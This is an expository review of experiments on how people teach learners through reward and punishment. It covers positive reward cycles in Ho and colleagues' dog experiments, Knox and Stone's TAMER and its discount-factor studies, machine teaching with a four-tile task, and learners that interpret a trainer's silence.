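People may need more than two perfect days before they stop rewarding a dog, so Experiment 2b gave 41 other people seven perfect days before the loop. The dog's net reward for the loop then averaged only 0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero, while correct steps still earned about 0.43 each. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may still have had a positive net reward, and that a teacher who wanted to close this one could easily have made its net reward clearly negative. This is fair, but Experiment 2b is still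 their weakest result against the payment hypothesis, because the one loop they tested no longer had a clearly positive net reward.

### A dog that takes advantage

In the third set of experiments, the dog actually learned, so participants could see the effects of their feedback. Ho and colleagues built six learners and assigned 30 people to each. Four were reward-maximising. Two of these were *model-free*, learning the value of each move by trial and error, and two were *model-based*, using a map they already had to plan. One of each kind started out neutral about untried moves, and the other started out optimistic about them, which made it more likely to explore. The remaining two were action-signalling learners. One treated all 2,592 policies as equally likely, and the other considered only the 398 that would be best for some assignment of −1, 0 or 1 to the tiles.

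Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the dog entered the house or had taken ten steps. Five buttons replaced the slider. In Experiment 3a, the dog made a random move one time in five. In 3b, it always made the move it currently estimated to be best, so that its mistakes were easier to interpret. In 3c, the dog was replaced by Alex, a four-year-old with muddy shoes who had to walk to the bathroom along a wooden floor and stay off the white carpet, and teachers could only praise or scold him.

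Before studying human teachers, Ho and colleagues checked that the task was teachable. They simulated a teacher who rewarded only reaching the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. This teacher succeeded with all six learners. A second simulated teacher, who rewarded each correct step and punished every other step, succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

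People's results resembled the second teacher's. They taught all the learners to stay on the path. In 3b, the reward-maximising dogs were 27 times as likely to be on a path tile as off it in the last four days. But only the action-signalling learners consistently went into the house, while the others stayed outside and collected rewards.

Among the reward-maximising learners, model-free ones completed the task more often across all ten days than model-based ones in each of the three experiments, although with Alex the model-based ones were catching up. For the dogs, neutral learners also did better than optimistic ones. So the learners that were worse at maximising reward were often easier to teach. A neutral, model-free dog that happens to find the house early may keep going there and never discover that walking in circles earns more reward.

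People did not remove the loops once a dog began to exploit them. Rewards for intermediate steps fell slightly over the ten days, but on average no faster for reward-maximising dogs than for the others. In 3a, the model-based dogs, which were the best at exploiting loops, got slightly larger rewards than the model-free ones.

This seems to contradict Sophie's Kitchen, where untrained players succeeded with a learner that maximised reward, but several differences between the tasks could explain it. Sophie received a small penalty for every step, and with Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, a learner would not benefit from the long loop in the garden and would barely benefit from the short one. Ho and colleagues also chose their map because sensible messages produce a loop on it, and they used it throughout, so we can't tell from their results how often people's feedback contains a harmful loop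 in other tasks.

### Do the loops show an intention to communicate?

People who create positive reward cycles may be trying to design incentives for a learner that looks ahead and doing it badly, so the cycles alone don't show that people use rewards to communicate. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create these cycles by mistake. We don't take a programmer's mistake of this kind as an attempt to communicate with her program.

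Perhaps the teachers thought that the dog was short-sighted. If it cares only about the next biscuit, rewarding each correct step is a perfectly good payment scheme, and payment and communication predict the same feedback. The questions about what a dog would prefer help here:

| Sequence offered to the dog | People who thought it would prefer nothing | No preference | People who thought it would prefer the sequence |
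|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scoldings, then 2 praises | 7 | 7 | 25 |
| 2 scoldings, then 4 praises | 3 | 1 | 35 |
| 1 shock, then 1 biscuit | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| 1 shock, then 2 biscuits | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| 1 shock, then 2 praises | 20 | 3 | 16 |

The second row contains the same feedback that the six-step loop would earn from a teacher who only praises and scolds, but in a different order. Almost everyone thought that the dog would accept this sequence, so they didn't believe that a dog ignores everything after the next moment. But a person may well believe that a dog would accept two scoldings for four praises, and also that no dog would plan a route through the garden to get them.

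The teachers themselves may have been short-sighted. Judging one step at a time is easier than working out the combined effect of the judgments, and it produces exactly the feedback that Ho and colleagues observed. Experiment 3 makes this explanation less convincing, because teachers there could watch the loop happen repeatedly and had a bonus at stake. Still, someone can see that a dog keeps turning back without realising that her own praise is the reason. She may conclude that the dog hasn't understood and praise the correct steps more, which would fit the slightly larger rewards for the model-based dogs. An experiment that told people how the learner worked, then checked whether they changed their feedback, would help to show whether teachers want to communicate or have failed to diagnose the problem. Ho and colleagues leave open for future work whether people can be brought to treat feedback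 purely as an incentive.

Misunderstanding of the task explains much less. Participants had to answer comprehension questions before they started, and 11 of the 16 who rewarded permitted tiles mentioned the house when describing in their own words what the dog should learn. The instructions' references to staying on the path and out of the garden may have had a subtler effect, since rewarding every path tile is a fairly literal way to teach that.

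The slider's labels clearly influenced people, who put 79% of their answers in Experiment 1a within 0.05 of one of the five marks. But different labels in Experiment 1b made no detectable difference to the loops, and the loops persisted with buttons in Experiment 3. It is harder to know how to add the numbers up. The instructions described the scale as balanced, but in the table, most people thought that two praises more than make up for two scoldings, and they disagreed about whether two praises make up for a shock. The average of 1.20 per lap is therefore only a rough guide to what participants thought they were giving. Their preference judgments are better evidence because they don't depend on the numbers.

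Ho and colleagues also argue that because real children and dogs are good at maximising rewards, feedback full of loops would mean either that people teach them very badly or that children and dogs treat feedback as communication. But real learners also have their own reasons to finish, as when a dog gets tired or wants to be indoors. In Experiment 1a the average lap earned 1.20 for six steps, or 0.2 per step, so a dog would gain nothing from another lap if the unpleasantness of each step even slightly outweighed that reward. The experiments deliberately left out such motives.

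What the teachers intended matters less to someone designing a learner than to a psychologist. Whatever their intention, a learner that treated their feedback as a judgment of each step learned the task, while one that tried to collect as much reward as possible usually didn't. The main uncertainty for designers is whether people would teach a machine the same way. Ho and colleagues never presented the learner as a robot or an AI system, and people might teach a machine differently if they believed it was built to collect points.

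The two uses of reward are also compatible. Ho and colleagues note that if rewards were arbitrary signals, a shock could just as well mean "correct". Nobody would use a shock that way, so the message seems to get its meaning from the fact that shocks hurt and biscuits taste good.

### Why a message can teach more than a reward

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues give reasons why people might have come to use rewards this way. Animal trainers have long taught sequences by *shaping*, or rewarding each step towards the goal. For example, to get a pigeon to peck a button, a trainer can give it food for moving towards the button, then for touching it, then for pecking it. Shaping can lead to the same kind of loop as in the garden, so the trainer has to punish every detour just enough, and a long task has many detours to watch for.

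If the learner takes the reward as information about the long-run value of a step, which Ho and colleagues call *value feedback*, the trainer doesn't have to do any of this. The learner can also draw conclusions about steps it has never taken. In their example, a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair next to a kitchen counter with a shiny knife on it. A child who sees what the chair was for can conclude that the counter and the knife are forbidden too. Praise for one option can likewise imply that the alternatives are no better. A learner that only adds up rewards can't infer this, because finding a biscuit behind one door gives it no information about what is behind the others.

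Some details of the dog experiments fit value feedback better than verdicts of right or wrong. In Experiment 2a and all three versions of Experiment 3, people gave more for correct steps closer to the house, by roughly 0.06 to 0.08 per step, whereas a teacher who meant only "correct" should reward every correct step equally. Long-run values rise in the same way. With a reward of 1 at the house and γ = 0.9, the four correct steps have Q-values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value feedback also makes better sense of the people who rewarded permitted tiles, because a step backwards along the path still leaves the dog able to get home and so has a positive value. This is reasoning after the fact, though, and growing excitement as the dog nears the door would explain the rising rewards just as well.

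A learner that treats praise as information should keep to the lesson after the praise stops. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which children got stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked. Three months after the rewards stopped, these children were still eating more of it than children who were only offered it. That is hard to explain if they were eating only to earn rewards. But the effect appeared with stickers as well as with praise, and the children may have come to like the vegetable by eating it.

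Using rewards as messages requires a learner that can work out what the teacher has in mind. Ho and colleagues use this to explain why other animals seldom teach by reward and punishment, even though they learn well from rewards. Meerkats, for example, instead teach their pups by bringing them dead or disabled scorpions to practise on. In a study of whether macaque mothers teach their infants to walk by encouraging them with a puckered face, the encouraged infants walked significantly more in only one of 12 weeks. The absence of good examples fits the theory, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect how hard this kind of teaching is to detect in the wild.

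### Punishments that do no harm

A biscuit is both a treat and a signal that the dog did well, so it is hard to know which of the two a teacher is relying on. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, separated the two by asking people about punishments that send a message without hurting anyone. People expected these to work as well as harmful punishments, and preferred them in some situations. They also readily looked for the message in a punishment, and expected the wrongdoer to learn more when the message was easier to understand.

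This is more direct evidence than the loops, because a teacher who relies purely on incentives has no reason to use a harmless punishment. However, much of it concerns what people expect punishment to do, not whether a harmless punishment changes behaviour as much as a painful one.

Ho and colleagues review earlier work that suggests the same thing. In one group of studies, people who had punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the wrongdoer showed that he understood why he had been punished. In another, learners who believed that the teacher didn't know their ability took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. Learners who believed that the teacher did know it did the opposite, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests low expectations.

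The action-signalling learner in the garden assumes that a reward means "correct", whoever gives it and whatever they know. By contrast, *What people learn from punishment* argues that people who watch a punishment judge the authority's motives and legitimacy while learning what it disapproves of. In the experiments behind it, which MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes, participants read about authorities punishing people in hypothetical societies. They rated how wrong the act was, how selfish and biased the authority was, and how much it cared about justice. How much the punishment changed these ratings depended on what participants already believed about the authority and the act. Two people could therefore learn different things from the same punishment, one about the act and the other about the authority.

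## Which learners people teach best: TAMER and the discount factor

A learner gains from the loops in Ho and colleagues' garden only if it looks ahead, so a designer could avoid the problem by giving the learner a low discount factor, which makes it short-sighted. Two computer scientists had done this ten years before the garden experiments were published.

### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the agent has to work out which earlier action deserves the credit. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer removes most of this difficulty because she can consider a move's long-term effects and judge it within seconds. Her feedback already accounts for those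 effects, so the agent only has to learn to predict that feedback.

At each step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It collects any feedback the trainer has given since the last step.
2. If there is some, the agent compares it with what its model predicted and shifts the model part of the way towards the actual feedback. If there is none, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or stopped training.
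3. It predicts the feedback for every move it could make now, and makes the one with the highest prediction.

Suppose a robot on the coloured tiles starts by predicting feedback of 0 for every move, and shifts its prediction for a move a fifth of the way towards each new piece of feedback on that move. When it goes right, the trainer presses "bad" (−1). The prediction for "right" on that tile falls to −0.2, so the next time the robot is there it tries another direction. If it goes up and she presses "good" (+1), the prediction for "up" rises to 0.2, and a second press raises it to 0.36. After many presses the prediction is close to 1, and more praise hardly changes it. Because the robot never adds up the praise it expects over several moves, it has no special reason to go round in a loop.

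Knox and Stone found that always choosing the move with the highest predicted reward from the trainer was enough to make their agents explore, because a trainer who dislikes a move keeps punishing it until the agent predicts more reward for another. They point out that this fails when the trainer doesn't know about a better move or can't tell how good it is.

People also need time to react, so in a fast task the agent has to decide which move a press was about. TAMER divides the credit for each press among recent moves according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one. In one of the tasks below, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If she presses just as a move ends, that move gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The move before it took place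 between 0.15 and 0.3 seconds before the press. It gets 25% of the credit because the part from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds covers a quarter of the assumed range. The two moves before that get 37.5% each. This method corrects for reaction time but not for anticipatory rewards like those in Sophie's Kitchen, which TAMER would still credit to earlier moves.

### From Tetris to bowling

Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two games in 2009. In Tetris, nine people trained agents by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. After two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game. Most of the self-learning programs in the comparison cleared about 0 lines at that stage, and the best cleared 5. Some of those programs did much better with far more practice, including one that cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games of practice. Most of the trainers had stopped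 giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further.

The other game was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for it. On average, these agents beat a standard reinforcement learner tuned to perform well over its first three attempts. A version tuned for 20 attempts caught up with them after about five attempts. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15, though four people are too few to show that a technical background makes no difference.

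These early agents relied on features researchers had chosen by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network, so the agent could learn from the pixels of the Atari game Bowling. To get by with little feedback, they first trained part of the network to compress images from random play, which needed no trainer. They also stored each press with the moves it might refer to, so the agent could learn from it repeatedly.

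They used a much longer window for delays, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, and learned from each press differently. Knox and Stone's agent in the valley adjusted its model until the average prediction for the recent moves, weighted by credit, matched the press. In Deep TAMER, the prediction for each move should match the press on its own, and an error counts for more if the trainer is more likely to have meant that move:

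error = probability that she meant this move × (predicted feedback − actual feedback)²

After 15 minutes of feedback, people had often trained a Deep TAMER agent to bowl better than they did. Several deep reinforcement learning programs of the time scored only 35 to 70 out of 270 after days of training. This comparison slightly overstates Deep TAMER's speed advantage, because the 15 minutes exclude its preparation on random play. Still, the agents that outplayed their trainers show that people can usefully judge bowling they couldn't have demonstrated.

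Later systems have kept the real-time feedback but changed how the learner uses it. GUIDE uses the stream of feedback directly as a reward and trains a model that continues to supply rewards after the person has left. In 2009, Knox and Stone guessed that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. If they do, a rating of 0.6 means something different early in training than it does later. GUIDE's successor, *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), addresses this problem by comparing only ratings given within a short period and turning them into preferences between pairs of moments.

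People may use the same rating to mean different things even when the agent isn't improving. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated a fixed set of clips and often gave different ratings to clips that had earned similar scores in the task. Simulated raters didn't do this. The paper presents the difference as a sign of preferences that the score doesn't capture. That may be right, but inconsistent rating would produce the same pattern.

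### What happens when the learner looks ahead

TAMER has a discount factor of 0. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone noticed that other researchers had also lowered the discount factor for human reward, without remarking on it. Their projects mostly used 0.7 to 0.9, while discount factors for programmed reward functions are rarely below 0.9. One exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one.

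They suspected the reason was that trainers give more positive than negative reward, which makes positive reward cycles likely. Among 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive reward in total, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight people whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game had praised more than they punished.

As a first test, they took the models of human reward that 19 people had produced in Mountain Car and had a reinforcement learner maximise them at various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result, with the car never leaving the valley. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models did. The car collected more predicted reward as its driving got worse. But these people had trained an agent with a discount factor of 0, and might have given different feedback to one that looked ahead.

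Knox and Stone therefore ran a new experiment in which people trained agents live, with different discount factors. They recruited the trainers online and asked them to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. To make the robot look ahead, they combined TAMER's model of the trainer's feedback with a planner that recalculated the long-run value of every square about 40 times per move. The robot's plan was nearly the best possible for the feedback that TAMER's model predicted, so any failure came from what the robot was maximising and not from poor planning.

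Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Each group had only seven to ten trainers, but robots with a discount factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with 0.9 or 1. The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. Of the 42 reward models people produced, 35 contained at least one positive reward cycle.

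Some trainers adapted to the robot they were given. All of those with a fully short-sighted robot gave mostly positive reward, while most of those with a discount factor of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. Within each group, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than any of the robots that did. One person training a robot at 0.9 reported that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. This partly conflicts with the results from the garden, where people did little to close the loops. The trainers in the maze may have learned to punish more, or those who punished more from the start may have been the ones who succeeded. Knox and Stone think that both happened.

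Punishing everything works in this maze because reaching the water is the only way to stop the punishment. It would be dangerous as a general rule. If a pit were closer than the water, a robot trained to end the punishment quickly would jump into the pit.

### Making the goal a way back to the start

A robot that reaches the water loses all the praise it could have earned by staying in the maze. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by having the robot plan as if reaching the water led back to the start, where it could earn more praise. They call this kind of task *continuing* rather than *episodic*.

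In the garden, if the teacher gives 1 for every correct step, the dog's best plan would then be to go home again and again. At γ = 0.9, an endless series of rewards of 1 is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 4.09 for the long loop and 5.76 for the short one. If the teacher adds the same amount c to every reward in a task that never ends, the value of every policy rises by c / (1 − γ), so the best policy stays the best. In a task that ends, the extra reward favours policies that put off the ending. The change doesn't fix everything, because a dog that gets 1 for any step on the path can also earn 10 by pacing back and forth.

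Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task, with 20 to 23 trainers per group. Success was generally high at every discount factor below 1. The rate of full success was highest at 0.99, but the differences among the groups below 1 were not significant. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time people had successfully trained a far-sighted agent by live reward alone.

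So far-sighted learners can learn from praise when they don't lose anything by finishing and can plan properly. The second condition is hard to meet outside a small maze. No robot can recalculate the value of every state in a real house 40 times per move, so practical programs concentrate on states near the current one.

Knox and Stone tested such a program in the same maze at γ = 0.99. It planned by trying out possible 40-move routes from its current square. The median robot took 250 moves to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the full planner. The probable cause is again too much praise. Every square starts with a value of 0, and praise raises the values of squares near the robot. The robot rarely updates distant squares, so they still look worthless and it stays where it is. The trainer can't correct this by praising moves near the water if the robot never goes there.

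One remedy would be to give unknown squares high initial values so that the robot explores them. Knox and Stone warn that the trainer would then have to watch the robot ignore her feedback for a long time while it explored.

Knox and Stone also ran the experiment with a pit that was closer to the start than the water was. The full planner on the continuing task again did best, but on the episodic task the weaker planner succeeded more often than the full one. They suggest that the weaker planner was less able to find the loops, which may also have been true of the weaker reward-maximising dogs in the garden.

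### What a short-sighted learner can't work out

Short-sighted learners are much easier to teach, but they need more detailed feedback. A learner with a discount factor of 0 learns only which move its trainer likes on each tile. It can't use the fact that there is water in the corner to find its own way there. The trainer has to judge every kind of move herself, which Knox and Stone call having to "micromanage" the agent.

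To see what difference this makes, they took the robots that had learned to reach the water reliably in the continuing task and tested them in new situations without further training. First, they started each robot from each of ten squares that were off the usual route and that it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten within 100 moves. The success rate was lower at smaller discount factors. However, the far-sighted robots may have passed through more of these squares during training, which could explain some of the difference.

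In the other, harder test, Knox and Stone blocked the best route two squares before the water, so the robot had to find a detour. Nine of the 19 robots at γ = 0.99 found one, as did one of 14 at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1, but none below 0.9. A robot that has learned only which moves its trainer liked has nothing to guide it when one of those moves becomes impossible.

More than half of the most successful group still failed the second test. A learner that looks ahead can work out a new plan only if the feedback contains information about the goal. A trainer who gives +1 for each move on the right route and −1 for any other teaches a far-sighted robot only the route. Participants described using such strategies, so Knox and Stone couldn't assume that human feedback would contain more than a route. Nine robots did find a detour, which suggests that the feedback sometimes contains more.

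The values TAMER learns reflect how good each move is, including its consequences, so they become wrong when the consequences change. Teaching a short-sighted learner takes less skill at designing rewards but more time, since the trainer has to teach it again whenever something moves. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for applications at the time, and far-sighted learning as the better aim for research.

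### A dog that starts next to the door

The maze experiments varied how far ahead the learner looked, but not how quickly it discarded what it had learned earlier. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied a task in which both matter.

A dog stands on the rightmost of four tiles in a row, with the door to its home immediately to the right. It can move only left or right, and its teacher wants it to learn to go right from every tile. If she only praises it for going home, it will keep going home from the last tile and never learn what to do on the others. So she first has to get it to walk away from home, by punishing steps to the right or rewarding steps to the left, and later reverse that lesson.

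Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people online and analysed the results of 749. Each person taught three dogs in turn, with up to 40 steps per dog. After each step, they set a slider between −1 and 1 or clicked "do nothing". A display above the garden showed how much the dog currently liked each direction on each tile and where it planned to go. Occasionally a squirrel appeared, and the dog chased it regardless of its plan.

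Each participant taught one of six kinds of learner. Four used Q-learning with discount factors of 0, 0.1, 0.45 and 0.9. Their learning rate was 0.9, compared with Sophie's 0.3, so each update almost replaced the previous value. The other two were simplified action-signalling learners, which ignored future reward. One added up all the feedback for each move on each tile, and the other averaged it. Unlike the learners in Ho and colleagues' garden, they didn't evaluate whole policies.

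The researchers also computed how an ideal teacher would proceed. It would lure the dog all the way to the left with the smallest possible rewards and punishments, then teach it to go right on each tile. This took 11 steps on average. People did much worse:

| Learner | Dogs successfully taught, with preview | Dogs successfully taught, without preview | Steps when successful, with preview | Steps when successful, without preview |
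|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51% | 47% | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47% | 47% | 21.3 | 22.5 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 37% | 35% | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22% | 25% | 22.0 | 25.2 |
| Action signalling, sum | 30% | 33% | 20.6 | 24.3 |
| Action signalling, average | 27% | 26% | 21.8 | 21.2 |

(The preview let some participants see how the feedback they were about to give would change the dog.)

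Participants weren't pressing at random. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of the feedback each person gave for each move, none of the 1,000 simulated dogs per person learned the task. People evidently understood, at least in part, that their feedback needed to change over time.

The numbers depend on a questionable exclusion. The researchers left out 203 dogs, 9% of the total, because they had learned in fewer than 11 steps. Some of these dogs were lucky. For instance, if a dog happens to walk left on every tile and its teacher punishes every step, it will learn the whole plan in four steps. But 11 was the ideal teacher's average, so even the ideal teacher must sometimes have needed fewer, and the rule probably removed some good teaching too. If quick successes were more common with some learners than others, the exclusion also affects the comparison between them.

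It is unlikely to explain the whole difference between discount factors of 0 and 0.9, which fits what Knox and Stone found in the maze. At 0.9, a dog can respond to feedback in ways that would baffle most teachers. Suppose the teacher gives 1 when the dog goes home from the last tile, which sets the value of that move at 0.9 if we count nothing after the door. She then gives 1 when the dog steps right from the tile before the last. The value of this step becomes 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.63, because it leads to a tile with a high-value move. Next, a squirrel draws the dog left from the last tile, and she gives the strongest punishment available. The value of going left there rises from 0 to 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1.63) ≈ 0.42, so the display shows that the dog likes the move more than before. With a discount factor of 0, the value would have fallen to −0.9.

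### Why action signalling did poorly here

In the garden, action-signalling learners were the ones people could teach. Here, people taught them successfully about a third of the time or less, compared with about half the time for the short-sighted Q-learner, although all three ignore future reward. Chuang and colleagues show that the averaging learner is the same as Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, except that its learning rate shrinks with every visit. The gap between its 26–27% success rate and the Q-learner's 47–51% therefore comes from how the dog weighs old feedback against new.

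The results look odd because Chuang and colleagues also prove, in the same paper, that an ideal teacher who knows how the learner works needs the same expected number of steps for every learner in this family, provided the learners start with the same preferences. The proof relies on the teacher being able to choose a reward of any size. A large enough reward or punishment can immediately put a move at any place in the dog's ranking, whatever the dog has already learned about it. Participants didn't have this option, because their slider only allowed rewards between −1 and 1.

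This could have hurt the action-signalling learners because of their update rules, though Chuang and colleagues did not test that explanation. Suppose the teacher lures the dog away from home by giving it a reward of 1 three times for going left from the last tile. Going right from there still has a value of 0.

- The adding learner now values going left at 3. The teacher has to give the full punishment four times to bring it below 0.
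- The averaging learner values it at 1, but also needs four full punishments, after which the average is −1/7.
- The short-sighted Q-learner values it at 0.999. One full punishment changes this to 0.1 × 0.999 − 0.9 ≈ −0.8.

The teacher can't give the four punishments in a row, either. Each time the dog goes left, it leaves the tile, and she can't punish it again until it comes back and repeats the mistake. With only 40 steps per dog, she can easily run out of time. If the slider had no limits, a single punishment of −4 would be enough for the adding learner.

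A careful teacher can still teach the task within the limits. If she lures the dog with rewards of 0.05, she can cancel three of them with one moderate punishment. The ideal teacher does this, using the smallest feedback that works. But someone with no reason to think the dog keeps a running total will probably reward it generously for doing what she wants. Chuang and colleagues note more generally that when feedback has limits, strong early feedback can make the later lesson slow or even impossible to teach.

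This would also explain why the same kind of learner did well in the garden. The correct moves there stayed the same throughout, so a long memory helped. In the row of four tiles, the teacher has to give false signals for a while. An action-signalling learner treats "go left" as evidence about the right plan, whereas a person might realise that the teacher was only trying to get her to the other end.

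Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume their students are predictable and respond strongly to the latest feedback. The success rates don't establish this, because a learner that almost forgets its previous lessons is easier to correct whatever the teacher believes about it. Its forgetfulness also has a drawback that this experiment wasn't designed to measure. A single press at −1 wiped out the lure, and a mistaken one would wipe out three good lessons just as easily. Giving recent feedback more weight, as Knox and Stone advise for TAMER, makes sense when a teacher teaches in stages or changes her mind, but a learning rate of 0.9 is an extreme way to do it.

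### Showing the teacher what the learner has learned

Chuang and colleagues' experiment also tested whether showing teachers the learner's inner workings helps, as it should if they do badly because they can't predict the learner. With the preview on, the arrows showing the dog's preferences changed as participants moved the slider, so they could try out different feedback before giving it. The preview didn't meaningfully raise the success rate for any learner, though it shortened successful teaching by about two steps on average, a small but statistically significant difference.

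This is weaker evidence against such displays than it may seem, because participants without the preview also had a detailed display, which showed the dog's current preferences and plan. A display that shows how one press changes one number also may not help much with a plan that requires several presses in the right order. Simpler displays have made a difference in other studies. In Sophie's Kitchen, players gave more guidance when they could see that Sophie was undecided. Knox and Stone mention an extension of TAMER that showed trainers either how confident the agent was or how well it had done so far, which changed how much feedback they gave and how well the agent learned.

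In *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) argue that teachers use a robot's visible behaviour to judge what it has learned, and often expect it to adapt while they are teaching. They propose a scale for how closely learning follows teaching. It runs from robots that don't learn from the interaction at all, to those that update once after the session, to those that update after each attempt or subtask, to those that update continuously.

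They applied the scale to 20 studies, which they call a preliminary effort and not a systematic review. In several of these studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, yet people exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing in response to it. When a robot did learn, but only after the session, people tended to give it repetitive demonstrations, partly because they couldn't see what it still needed to learn. On this account, the short-sighted dog with a high learning rate may have been easy to teach partly because its plan could change visibly after a single press.

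A visible response can also mislead teachers. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback much more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy. Of the studies Dallas and colleagues reviewed, the one closest to their picture of pure continuous learning used a robot whose gaze made it seem to follow the lesson, although its internal model never changed.

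## What silence and fading praise tell a learner

A TAMER agent learns nothing from a move its trainer doesn't respond to, even though the lack of a response is often informative. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can conclude that it did something wrong. If its owner only scolds, the dog should instead take silence as a sign that it did something right.

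*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents two learners that account for a trainer's feedback habits. Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL) requires the designer to specify those habits in advance, while Inferring SABL (I-SABL) infers them during training.

### How a learner can interpret silence

Loftin and colleagues distinguish four training strategies. A *balanced* trainer usually rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones. A *reward-focused* trainer rewards correct actions and stays silent after wrong ones, while a *punishment-focused* trainer punishes wrong actions and stays silent after correct ones. An *inactive* trainer rarely responds to either.

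Three numbers describe a trainer in this model. She misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action she thinks is correct, and with probability μ₋ after one she thinks is wrong. If the action really was correct, her possible responses have these probabilities:

- praise: (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊)
- punishment: ε(1 − μ₋)
- silence: (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

If the action was wrong, ε and 1 − ε swap places. Take a reward-focused trainer who errs 10% of the time, and who stays silent after 10% of the actions she thinks are correct and 90% of those she thinks are wrong:

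| Response | Probability after a correct action | Probability after a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Punishment | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Silence | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The trainer is nine times as likely to punish a wrong action as a correct one, and about 4.6 times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a correct one, so her silence works as a mild punishment. Suppose a dog can run in four directions, considers them equally likely to be correct, and runs left. Praise would raise the probability it assigns to left being correct from 0.25 to 0.75, silence would lower it to 0.07, and explicit punishment would lower it to 0.04.

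If the trainer were punishment-focused, with the two rates of silence swapped, the same silence would raise the dog's belief in "left" to 0.60. If she were balanced and stayed silent 10% of the time in both cases, silence would not change the dog's belief.

I-SABL has to find out which of these trainers it has. It starts with a guess about the correct action in every situation, and checks whether silence has mostly followed the actions that this guess counts as correct or the others. It uses the answer to decide how much a silence should count, revises its guess, and repeats this until the guess stops changing. In each situation, it chooses the action with the highest score:

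score = α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

The weight β is negative if silence seems to mean "wrong" and positive if it seems to mean "right". If the learner were certain that its trainer was the one in the table, α would be about 2.2 and β about −1.5, so three silences would count for slightly more than two punishments.

### Who stays silent, and when

Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. Every two seconds, a rat came from one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The trainer could reward or punish the dog, or do nothing. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) added studies with paid workers on the website Mechanical Turk, in which a robot, a snake or an arrow sometimes replaced the dog.

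Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, gave 30 other Mechanical Turk workers a longer task. The workers trained a dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room" in a small house. Both teams classified each trainer by whether she responded to more than half of the correct actions and whether she responded to more than half of the wrong ones.

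| Trainers and task | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, rats | 41% | 55% | 3% | 1% |
| Paid workers, rats or similar | 86% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Paid workers, house | 2% | 4% | 14% | 81% |

(The percentages are shares of training sessions for the first two rows and of classified strategies for the third.)

How the trainers were recruited explains part of the difference between the first two rows. Many volunteers came from online dog-training groups, and in the larger volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to focus on rewards. Loftin and colleagues also excluded paid sessions in which the learner got fewer than half of the situations right, which probably removed some trainers who hardly responded.

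The learner's appearance had no significant effect on the strategies people used. When the dog cried out after a punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% in the ordinary version. Loftin and colleagues conclude that the cry made people more likely to focus on rewards, but the difference was not significant in their tests.

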